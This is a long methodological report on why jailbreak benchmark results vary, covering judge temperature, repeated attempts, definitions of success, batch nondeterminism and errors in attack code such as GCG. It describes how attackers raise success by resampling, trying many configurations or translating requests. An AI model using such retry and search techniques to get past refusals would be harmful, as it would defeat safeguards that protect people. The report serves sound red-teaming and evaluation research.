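Part of the instability comes from having three labels, whereas many benchmarks use only a yes or no verdict. When Larsen merged partial compliance with full compliance, the mean flip rate over all 20 responses fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Merging partial compliance with refusal instead lowered the rate to 11.4%.

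The judge also adds some of the variation between runs. Larsen used Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge at its default temperature of 1, so it could label the same text differently in different runs. To measure how often it did, Larsen looked at the requests for which a model wrote exactly the same text in all five runs at T = 0. Llama did so for 643 requests, and the judge's labels differed between runs for one of them. Qwen 2.5 did so for 154, and the labels differed for nine (5.8%).

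The judge therefore caused at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at T = 0. It could have caused many more, about 51 if the 5.8% rate for identical text held across all 876 requests. This estimate is rough, because requests that draw identical text may be easier or harder to judge than the rest. The same calculation for Llama gives one or two flips out of about 45, so most of Llama's flips were real changes in what the model wrote.

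Instability also varied widely by topic. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By that rule, 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The sorting is only approximate, since the unstable requests about copyright, hacking and misinformation add up to 132, more than the highest total the study gives for any model (125). Still, if copyright accounts for about as much of the instability as these figures suggest, a test with few copyright requests would look far more repeatable than Larsen's.

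### The judge's temperature

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, varied the temperatures of the judge and the tested model separately. They ran four published attacks on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using requests from JailbreakBench. The judges were two sizes of Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The researchers could also require up to ten harmful verdicts in a row before counting an attack as successful.

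With the judge at temperature 0, requiring ten agreeing verdicts before counting an attack as successful changed nothing, because the judge repeated its first verdict every time. With the judge at temperature 1, success rates fell by 15 to 54 percentage points. The largest fall was for an attack that works over several turns of conversation. Under the ten-verdict requirement, it succeeded 86% of the time with the judge at temperature 0 and 32% with the judge at temperature 1. The paper's introduction describes the effect as an increase of up to 54 points, which doesn't match its results.

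Much of that fall comes from the ten-verdict rule, which magnifies small amounts of noise. If a judge calls a harmful response harmful with probability p, the chance that it does so ten times in a row is p^10. A p of about 0.91 would reduce 86% to 32%, whereas a single verdict from the same judge would have given about 78%. If the judge always called some responses harmful and called the others harmful half the time, a single verdict would have given about 59%. The figures that Monteuuis and colleagues published for this attack do not show which of these cases is closer to what happened.

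They recommend setting the judge's temperature to 0 or reporting how many verdicts a success required. Both are sensible, but temperature 0 makes a judge consistent, not necessarily accurate. If the judge gives "harmful" a 60% probability, it will return that verdict on every run, whether or not the response is harmful. To show the judge's uncertainty, a tester could take ten verdicts at the normal temperature and record the share that were "harmful". This gives a less extreme figure than counting only unanimous verdicts.

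### Whether to report the tested model's temperature

Changing the tested model's temperature from 0 to 1 moved success rates by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction. Monteuuis and colleagues concluded from this that this temperature "need not be reported".

Their evidence is too weak to support that. The main text describes a set of ten requests, while the appendix gives 1,000, which is impossible because JailbreakBench has only 100. Nearly all the published percentages are even numbers, which fits ten requests run with five seeds each, so each run would count for 2 percentage points. With 50 runs, the difference between two rates near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points. The true margin is probably wider, since five runs of one request are not five independent tests. An 18-point change could therefore be due to chance, but the study could also have missed a real change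 of that size. If the study did somehow use 1,000 requests, the margin would be under 5 points, and 18 points would be a large, real effect that readers should know about.

The design also seems to have missed the kind of instability that Larsen found. With the judge at temperature 0, ten verdicts always agreed, even though the tested model normally ran at 0.5. That would be unlikely if the model had written a new response for each verdict, so the judge apparently scored the same response ten times. If so, the study shows how the average success rate varied with temperature, but not whether an attack prompt that worked once would work again.

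The advice holds up better for ranking attacks, because the order of the attacks stayed the same at every temperature. But a safety benchmark publishes rates and grades for particular systems, and Monteuuis and colleagues expect their methods to support MLCommons' security benchmarks. Reports for that use should include the temperature, which they themselves call good practice in their summary. It is one number, and an attacker can't learn anything about the prompts from it.

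### Why results vary at temperature 0

There are no random draws at T = 0, so Llama's flips there must have another cause, which starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers in these calculations in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Because of the rounding, the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,238 rounds to 1,240.

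The order changes because a server usually processes several people's requests together, in a batch. To save time, the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. Thinking Machines showed that this is the main cause of the variation. A server that received the same set of requests again would produce the same output, but users can't control what other users send. *DiFR* (2025) reports that in "mixture-of-experts" models, which pass each token to a few of many specialised parts, the choice of parts can also depend on the rest of the batch.

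These rounding differences are tiny, and they change which token the model picks only when the top two are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 gave it as New York City.

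Most such changes would not affect a safety verdict. Qwen 2.5's text varied at T = 0 for more than 80% of Larsen's requests, but the label changed for only 9.2%. The verdict is at risk when, at some point in the text, the model gives refusing and answering nearly equal probability. In the worked example, a lead of 2 is far too large for rounding to reverse.

Fixing the random seed does not guarantee the same result. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed fixes the random draws but not the arithmetic that produces the probabilities. Above T = 0, rounding shifts those probabilities slightly, so the same draw can select a different token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examines this effect.

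Commercial services show the same behaviour. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that differences were rare across thousands of responses from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds, and that they clustered at a small number of token positions. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two of Anthropic's models at temperature 0. The responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

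Engineers can remove the variation by making the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The fix slows the software down. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used open program for running models, soon adopted the method.

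Later work tries to reduce the slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) presents a system that generates text at normal speed, checks it in a fixed way and goes back when the check gives a different result. It does this only for requests that need repeatable output, so the slowdown is roughly proportional to their share of the traffic, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). A company could therefore give safety testers repeatable answers without slowing the service for everyone else. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) instead tests whether extra training can make a model's choices less sensitive to batching.

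*DiFR* notes that the fixed-order method gives identical results only with the same model, software and type of chip, so an evaluator who wants another laboratory to match a run exactly has to publish all three. Larsen lists them, but used the software's default settings and suggests stricter ones for future work. On Thinking Machines' account, those stricter settings may not be enough, because they make a calculation repeatable for a given batch, but the result can still depend on the batch's size.

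### Many current models have no temperature setting

A tester can choose a temperature for any open-weight model. For many of the leading commercial models, the company no longer offers the choice.

| Model | Can a user set the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | No |
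| Claude Opus 5 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5, through OpenRouter | The service ignores the setting |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which does not cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The document tells developers to remove the temperature setting from any request that uses reasoning, and Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason. The restriction goes back at least to GPT-5, which returned an error if a request included a temperature, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*.

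Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out the temperature setting, warns that some values produce an error, and says Opus 5 has the same restriction. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to many companies' models, says that any non-default temperature fails. The evidence on Google's models is weaker. An example in TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, a guide to another such tool, sends a temperature of 0.3 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this does not establish what Gemini 4 accepts.

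A tester who gets an error at least knows that the setting is unavailable. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores a temperature setting for Claude Sonnet 5 instead of rejecting it. This is worse for reproducibility, because a tester could ask for temperature 0, get normal-looking answers and publish a setting that never took effect. Sending the same prompt several times would often reveal the problem, since widely different answers are unlikely at temperature 0.

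JailbreakBench's rule that models run at temperature 0 therefore cannot apply to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. A test at the company's own setting still measures what customers will get, because they cannot change the setting either, but testers can measure the random variation only by repeating requests. The restriction causes more difficulty when one of these models grades responses. Testers cannot follow Monteuuis and colleagues' advice to set the judge's temperature to 0, so they have to take repeated verdicts or use an open-weight judge.

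### How many requests and how many repeats

A success rate can be off for two reasons. The tester may have picked requests that are unusually easy or hard for the model to refuse, and the model may have given lucky or unlucky responses to them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. Written for a safety test with n requests and K responses to each, Miller's formula is:

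variance of the measured rate = (B + W / K) / n

B is the variation in true compliance rates between requests, and W is the average variation between repeated responses to the same request. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

Suppose half of a large pool of requests behave like the first request in the worked example and half like the second. At T = 1 their compliance rates are 38.1 percentage points below or above the average of 50%, so B is 0.381 squared, or 0.145. W is 0.119 × 0.881, or 0.105. These values give the following margins of error.

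| Requests | Responses to each | Total responses | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 9.8 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 8.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 7.7 points |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 7.5 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |

A thousand responses to a thousand different requests give a margin less than half as wide as a thousand responses to a hundred requests. For a fixed number of responses, W contributes the same amount however they are divided among requests, so the margin is narrowest when every response goes to a new request, which makes B's contribution as small as possible. Repeating the same requests reduces only W's contribution, and B / n remains however many repeats are run. Repeating the 24 requests that MLCommons has for each hazard would therefore improve its results by hazard only by a limited amount.

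The formula also shows why testing at T = 0 does not make a result more precise. In this example, W falls to zero, but B rises from 0.145 to 0.25 because every request either always succeeds or always fails. With one response per request, the margin is 9.8 points at every temperature, and at T = 0 repeats cannot reduce it.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and gives two examples. If a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, moving from T = 1 to T = 0 triples the variance between questions. If they are spread evenly from a third to 100%, the move also raises the average score from 67% to 75%, so the tester would be measuring something different.

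#### A margin for the same prompts and a margin for new ones

The margins in the table show how far the score might differ from the score on all such requests. A narrower question is whether a second run of the same prompts should match the first. Both runs use the same requests, so only W matters. In the example, with 100 requests, two runs should usually agree within the following margins.

| Settings | Second tester uses the same requests | Second tester writes new requests |
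|---|---|---|
| T = 1, one response each | 9.0 points | 13.9 points |
| T = 1, ten responses each | 2.8 points | 10.9 points |
| T = 0, one response each | 0 in principle | 13.9 points |

Withholding attack prompts makes errors in a published score harder to detect. With ten responses per request, a second laboratory that has the prompts could detect an error of about 3 points. A laboratory that had to write comparable prompts could not confidently detect an error smaller than about 11 points, even if its prompts came from the same pool, and in practice they would differ in other ways too. Controlled access can allow the more sensitive check without publication, as long as the reviewers run the test again and don't just read the code.

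Evaluators who keep their prompts private could still publish both margins and the verdict on each request, with the request identified only by a number. Readers could then compare two systems request by request, which is more precise than comparing two averages because the same requests tend to be hard for both systems. By Miller's formula, this halves the variance of the difference if the two systems' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, although the example in Miller's paper mistakenly gives a reduction of a third.

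In all these calculations, the number of requests means the number of base requests. Ten attack prompts made from one base request are likely to succeed or fail together, so applying ten attacks to 100 base requests does not give 1,000 independent tests. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for questions that shared a passage made the margin of error three times as wide.

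#### When repeats are worth the cost

Repeats are still useful when a tester wants to know about individual requests. Larsen found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict from five responses for 98.7% of requests at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1. The majority of three responses matched it for 94.8% of requests at T = 1. Larsen therefore recommends one response at T = 0, three at low temperatures and at least five at higher ones. The match rates overstate how reliable small samples are, because the responses being checked were among the five that made up the majority.

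For an overall rate, Miller's rule is to stop adding repeats once W / K is much smaller than B. In the worked example at T = 1, five responses reduce W / K to about a seventh of B, and further repeats add almost no precision.

Five runs are far too few to call a particular request safe. A model that complies with a request 45% of the time still has about a 5% chance of refusing it five times in a row. A model that complies 26% of the time has about the same chance of refusing ten times in a row.

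## Does a re-run measure the same thing? Attempts and definitions of success

Two laboratories can send the same attack prompts to the same model at the same temperature and publish very different success rates if they count successes differently. A laboratory may judge a single response to each request, or collect fifty and count the request as a success if any of them is harmful. It may also count every response that isn't a refusal as a success, or only those that would help a criminal.

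### How repeated attempts raise the rate

Suppose that each time a reader asks the detective chatbot for a particular murderer, it gives the name with probability p. It keeps the secret on one attempt with probability 1 − p and, if the attempts are independent, on K attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

best-of-K rate = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400, even though the attack is no better on the 400th attempt than on the first. The formula does not hold exactly for attackers who study each refusal and revise the prompt, because their attempts are not independent.

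The chance p that a single attempt succeeds differs between requests in a benchmark. Suppose two models both have a one-shot rate of 10%. On the first, every request succeeds 10% of the time. On the second, a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do.

| What counts as a success | Every request works 10% of the time | A tenth of requests always work |
|---|---|---|
| One response, harmful | 10% | 10% |
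| At least one harmful response in ten | 65% | 10% |
| At least one harmful response in 100 | Over 99.99% | 10% |
| Ten harmful responses in ten | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

These two models are the extremes. Any model with a one-shot rate of 10% has a best-of-10 rate between 10% and 65%, and a reader can't tell where in that range it falls without knowing how much p varies between requests. Lowering the temperature makes a model more like the second one, so it can reduce the best-of-K rate even when the one-shot rate stays the same.

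The right rule depends on how the result will be used. If the publisher wants to know how many leaks to expect from readers who ask once, the one-shot rate is enough. With 1,000 such requests a day, either model leaks the ending about 100 times. If one leaked ending on a fan site would spoil the book for everybody, the publisher needs the best-of-K rate, with K set to the number of tries a determined reader would make.

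For an engineer who has to fix the chatbot, the useful rule is to count a prompt as successful only if it works in all ten attempts. If a prompt always worked before the fix and fails afterwards, that is good evidence that the fix had an effect, whereas a prompt that worked 10% of the time would probably fail on the next try even without the fix. A second laboratory can also use this rule to identify which individual successes it should expect to see again.

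*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) argues for the stricter rule, under which all K attempts must succeed, and calls published success rates "systematically inflated" because a single success is usually enough. That criticism is fair only if readers want to know how many requests an attack succeeds on every time. A one-shot rate is not inflated as a measure of how often a single attempt succeeds. Under the strict rule, the expected rate is the average of p^K over the requests, where p is the chance that one attempt at a given request succeeds. Requiring ten successes lowered the rates in the paper's main comparison by 12 to 24 percentage points, but the judge apparently scored the same response each time, so ten new responses could have given a quite different figure.

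### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Few evaluators can collect a thousand responses to every request, but an attacker with a script can. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict attack success at that scale from a smaller test. They ran three attacks on two models, using 159 requests from HarmBench.

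The obvious method, putting each request's observed success rate over 100 attempts into the best-of-K formula, underestimated the true rate at 1,000 attempts by 12 percentage points on average. The error comes from requests that rarely work. A request that works 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts, in which case the tester would record p as zero, even though the request is almost certain to work at least once in 1,000.

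Feng and colleagues instead described the spread of p with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. From this they derived a rule for extending a measured rate at n attempts to a larger number, N:

rate at N = 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n / N)^α

Here α comes from fitting the curve to the test results. If attacks have succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts, the predicted rate after 1,000 is 87% when α is 0.5 and 75% when α is 0.2. One passage in the paper says a small α means fast growth, but the formula gives the opposite. The average error fell to 1.7 points.

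The rule is inherently pessimistic because a Beta distribution does not allow for requests that a model always refuses, so the predicted rate approaches 100% as N grows. It would fail badly on the second model in the table above. It worked well up to 1,000 attempts on the models that Feng and colleagues tried, but they have shown little beyond that.

Their results also show that which attack looks more dangerous can depend on the number of attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another when each had a single attempt but better when each had 15.

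### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue more generally that a success rate is an estimate of some underlying quantity, and that comparing two rates makes sense only if the quantities match and the test measures both accurately. In their analogy to drug trials, comparing the two-year survival rate on a new drug with the three-year rate on an old one would not show that the new drug is better.

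In a jailbreak test, the threat model defines what is being measured. A threat model, in the sense used here, specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers have, how common each goal is, and what resources attackers can use. The tester also has to choose how to combine the results for each goal, for example by counting a goal as achieved if at least one of K attempts succeeds. None of this is directly observable, so the tester substitutes a judge for the definition of success and a list of base requests for the attackers' goals. Either substitute may be a poor one.

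Their main example of mismatched quantities is a published comparison on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model. It reported success rates of 89% for a new method, which varied the text-generation settings, and 31% for GCG. But the new method had 392 responses to each request, eight at each of 49 settings, while GCG had one. A request with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

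To measure how much the settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting. The one-shot rate stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to work, while others went from almost no chance of working to a small one, which becomes a large chance over 49 attempts. The effect attributed to the settings in the original comparison therefore came mostly from the number of tries. The result is less clear for the smaller 7B chat model, whose one-shot rate also rose with temperature.

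They then sent the 7B model 160 plain requests, with no attack, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, the judge called at least one response harmful. The requests came from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 attacks, in which the best attack on that model scored 88% and many scored below 60%, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Models can also ramble at such a high temperature, and the 83% figure depends on an automatic classifier to tell rambling from help. Even so, an attack that had 50 tries should count as effective only if it beats 50 repeats of the plain request.

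The same 160 requests illustrate the second kind of failure, where the test does not measure what it is supposed to. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% on OpenAI's models for political activities that OpenAI's policy forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with the policy and found that answering one would clearly break it, seven were borderline, and two were plainly harmless. Several only asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign emails, so a "yes" counted as a jailbreak.

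They object to comparing hazard categories for a similar reason. If the requests about one hazard are blunt and those about another are subtle, the difference in success rates may reflect how the requests were written rather than the model's weaknesses.

### One attack with many settings

Attacks also have settings, and a tester who tries several has to decide which result to report. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) reports tests of one attack in nine configurations on the small open model Mistral-7B, using 100 requests from HarmBench. The best configuration succeeded on 69% of requests and the average one on 39.7%, but for 88% of requests at least one configuration succeeded. A second attack, tested in 36 configurations, had a wider gap between the best result (81%) and the average (15.9%), and for every request at least one configuration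 succeeded.

They propose publishing all three figures, and all three are useful. The average applies to an attacker who picks a configuration blindly, the best applies to one who has read the research, and a defender can use the combined figure to see how many requests need attention. But the combined figure is also a best-of-K rate, since nine configurations mean at least nine attempts. Running the best configuration nine times would also have raised its 69% success rate, so some of the increase to 88% may come from the extra attempts rather than the variety of configurations.

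An evaluator can publish these figures without naming the attack or its settings. MLCommons' benchmark tuned each attack on a few requests and kept the settings that worked best. For a benchmark like this, the average would show how much the tuning contributed.

### What counts as harmful help

The simplest definition of success is that the model did not refuse. A program can check this by searching each response for phrases such as "I cannot help", a method known as keyword matching or string matching. This method takes little computation, is repeatable, and was common in early jailbreak papers.

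Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed how badly a reported success rate can mislead. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time, and gave a truncated example in which the model seemed to be giving dangerous instructions. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the full responses, they found them mostly vacuous or incoherent.

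Their alternative, StrongREJECT, asks a language model three things about each response: whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The last two are ratings from 1 to 5, which the software rescales to run from 0 to 1. The score is then:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so any refusal scores zero. A response that doesn't refuse and is rated 4 for specific and 3 for convincing scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.625. A response that agrees to help and then offers nothing also scores close to zero.

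To check the method, five people rated each of 1,361 responses, and the median of their ratings served as the human score. On the same scale from 0 to 1, string matching scored responses an average of 0.484 higher than the human raters did, compared with 0.012 for StrongREJECT and 0.013 for HarmBench's judge.

Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse, which is one reason a model can stop refusing without giving useful help. They applied 37 jailbreaks to requests sent to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers nearly anything, and to ordinary exam questions given to GPT-4o. Neither set of prompts would normally lead to refusals, so a drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to reduce quality the most.

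StrongREJECT does not check whether an answer is true. Four possible responses from the detective chatbot show how the definitions differ. The third column uses the standard from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), which counts a willing attempt as harmful even if the content is wrong.

| Response to a request for the murderer's name | Keyword matching | Compliance | StrongREJECT | Reveals the secret |
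|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translates the question and stops | Success | Failure | Failure | No |
| Confidently names the wrong person | Success | Success | Probably success | No |
| Says "I cannot help", then gives a strong hint | Failure | Probably success | Depends on whether the judge sees a refusal | Nearly |
| Names the murderer | Success | Success | Success | Yes |

The right definition of success depends on the hazard. Incorrect instructions for committing a crime may be useless, but a threatening letter is harmful whether or not its contents are true, and defamation is harmful because it is false. A benchmark that covers several hazards may therefore need more than one definition, and its developers should specify which applies to each hazard.

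The choice of requests also affects how safely evaluators can publish the results. Souly and colleagues picked 313 requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that releasing a model's responses would add little danger. This choice also makes the test less informative about whether a model would provide help that is hard to find.

### Three judges on the same attacks

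Nguyen and colleagues compared three definitions of success. They tested each of eight attacks with 50 requests on three small models, which gave 150 cases per attack. They scored the results by keyword matching, with a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, and with a rubric judge (Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's instructions). A rubric score above 0.5 counted as a success.

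| Attack category | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first among the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the rubric judge. This is partly because some responses simply translate the request back into English, without refusing or helping. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 did this.

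The other rows show that the judges differ in more than strictness. The classifier found no successes among the fictional scenarios, where the rubric judge found 56 of 150, but it counted far more translation attempts as successes than the rubric judge did. Nobody labelled the responses independently, so the study doesn't show which judge was right. The rubric judge is also not entirely neutral, since the same Qwen model wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, to which it gave the highest average score. For a related reason, JailbreakBench forbids submitters to use its judge while developing an attack.

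A small error in such a rubric can change what it measures. Nguyen and colleagues disclose that the thesis behind their study left the rescaling step out of its equation. As written, that equation would give any response that was not a refusal a score of at least 1, so with a threshold of 0.5 the rubric would only test whether the model refused. They say the scoring code still needs checking.

#### A ranking that reversed

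Nguyen and colleagues then changed the number of attempts for two of the attacks on Vicuna. Under the rubric judge, the fictional-scenario attack's success rate rose from 32% to 66% of requests when they allowed five responses per request instead of one. A rewriting attack's rate fell from 64% to 16% when they ran one search of up to five rounds instead of five separate searches of that length.

With 50 requests, the margin of error is roughly 19 points on the first gap and 17 on the second, treating the two sets of results as independent. Both gaps are larger, so the reversal probably isn't due to sampling error. But the study reports no significance tests and did not repeat the full runs, so it doesn't directly measure how much the rates vary from run to run.

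The cause is harder to identify because cutting the rewriting attack to one search reduced both its responses and its starting points, and a search that starts badly may never recover. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects. They could have done so by keeping all five searches and allowing each only one round, which would also have given five responses. The first attack's rise from 32% to 66% falls within the 32% to 85% range allowed by the best-of-five formula, so it needs no special explanation.

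#### A hundred plain repeats

In the last experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times with no attack, at a temperature of 0.8. With a single response per request, none had succeeded under any of the three judges. With 100, the success rate was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric judge. A human reviewer with no fixed criteria put it at about 42%.

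They suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out. The result fits that, but it could also come from judging errors, which would be less worrying. A judge that wrongly flags a fraction f of safe responses will flag at least one of K safe responses with probability 1 − (1 − f)^K, assuming its mistakes are independent. An f of only 0.7% would produce a 50% success rate from 100 safe responses. The manual review suggests that most of the successes were real, but settling how many would require proper labels. The description of the method also doesn't make clear whether the rubric judge saw all 100 responses or only one that another program had picked.

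### False alarms add up too

Schwinn and colleagues studied this problem on a larger scale. They collected responses that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, from several attacks on four open models, and had people label 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people considered 5,205 harmless and 1,437 harmful. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.) Differences in definition don't easily explain the disagreement between the judge and the labellers, since the labellers counted wrong information as harmful if the model was trying to comply.

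A judge can be accurate on average and still be wrong about most of the responses it flags. Suppose an attack generates 10,000 responses, of which ten are harmful, and the judge catches all ten but also flags 0.5% of the safe ones. It will flag about 60 responses, about 50 of them wrongly. Attacks that keep sampling until the judge reports a success are especially likely to end on a wrongly flagged response.

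Schwinn and colleagues found that four judges did little better than a coin flip, but only tested them on responses that another judge had flagged, balanced between harmful and harmless. This selection removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so the four judges would be right much more often in an ordinary run. MLCommons' labelled sample may have been unusually hard for a similar reason.

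Schwinn and colleagues recommend multiplying a measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. If a judge flags 40% of responses and half of those are harmful, the corrected rate is 20%. This correction removes false alarms but does not add back harmful responses the judge missed. For a best-of-K rate, the tester would need the judge's precision on whole requests rather than single responses, because one request can produce several false alarms.

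A judge's errors also distort comparisons between systems when one system's style is harder to judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both produce harmful responses half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The judge could still report 60% harmful responses for the first system and 46% for the second, if it catches 90% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the second. Evaluators should therefore publish both kinds of error for each system, not just overall accuracy.

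In another cited case, the choice of judge changed which model appeared more vulnerable. An attack succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by fixed rules, but 64% and 36% when scored by ChatGPT.

### What a protocol must state

Monteuuis and colleagues propose reporting at least three items: how many successes in a row a prompt needed during the search for attacks, how many it needed during scoring, and the judge's temperature. This list is too short because it omits the definition of success, and changing that definition shifted one of Nguyen and colleagues' results by 93 points. A fuller statement for the detective chatbot might look like this:

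| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Base requests | The murderers in 200 novels, drawn at random from the publisher's catalogue |
| Definition of success | The response names the murderer, or gives a hint from which most readers could work it out |
| Unit | Requests, each with equal weight |
| Attempts | Ten new responses to each request, of which at least one must succeed |
| Search | Three fixed versions of the attack, with no revision after a refusal |
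| Reported rate | The best version, the average and the share of requests that gave way to any version |
| Baseline | The plain request, with ten responses, and with thirty for comparison with all three versions together |
| Judge | Version, instructions, temperature and threshold; it sees every response |
| Judge's errors | Missed leaks and false alarms, separately for each system and attack category |

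The baseline needs as many responses as the attack, or the extra tries will make the attack look more effective than it is. MLCommons' Resilience Gap avoids this particular problem because it compares shares of responses, so making more attempts doesn't by itself raise the gap.

An evaluator can publish every item in the table while keeping the attack prompts private. If the evaluator also withholds the judge's instructions, outsiders can't apply the same definition of success and have to rely on the published error rates.

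Evaluators could also spare readers from depending on one choice of K. If they give each request n responses and publish the number that were harmful, c, anyone can estimate the best-of-K rate for any K up to n. Feng and colleagues describe the formula, which comes from research on computer-written code:

best-of-K rate for one request = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K responses from n. If 2 of 20 responses are harmful, the best-of-5 rate is 45%. Averaging over the requests gives the rate for the whole test, and a similar calculation gives the rate at which all K succeed. The evaluator needs to publish only a list of request numbers and counts.

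Even if two laboratories fully report their attempts and definitions of success, one laboratory's requests may be harder to refuse than the other's. To measure that difference, they would have to test at least one model on both sets of requests.

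## Can a published attack be run again? Code errors and changing models

A second laboratory can use the same requests, attack prompts, settings and definition of success as the first and still get a different result. Its software may pass the prompts to the model in a slightly different form, or the model's developer may have changed or retired the model since the first test.

### Errors in shared attack code

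*AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich that contains twelve attacks and corrects errors in existing jailbreak code. One error concerns attacks such as GCG, which search for sequences of tokens that make a model comply. A user can send only text, which the system splits into tokens, but a search can find sequences that no text would produce. Suppose a search on the detective chatbot adds tokens beginning with "word" to a request that ends in "cross". When someone sends the result as text, the system may read "crossword" as a single token, so the chatbot receives a different sequence from the one the search tested.

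Earlier tools missed such cases because they checked only the added part, while AdversariaLLM checks the whole conversation. Across 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, it rejected 56.4% of candidates, compared with 54.7% for an existing tool. The difference is small, but it affected 94% of the runs.

Other errors involve the chat template, the hidden markers that show a model where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Some shared templates differ from the developer's own, and some code misplaces spaces or uses the wrong end marker. Correcting the token and template errors raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, requests and attack, so the faulty code had made those models look safer than they were. Errors can also make a model look less safe, because a test that feeds tokens directly into the model may record successes that nobody could reproduce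 by typing.

Testers often save time by running prompts of different lengths in one batch, but this can change the model's answers. With the standard function in Hugging Face's software, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same 256-token answer in a batch as it did when run alone only 19% of the time, even with random word choice turned off. A corrected function raised this to 71%. The original differences were much too large to be rounding errors.

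Researchers also split datasets in non-standard ways, so two papers that name the same benchmark may have used different requests. *AdversariaLLM* itself lists 520 requests for HarmBench, ten more than HarmBench's creators do.

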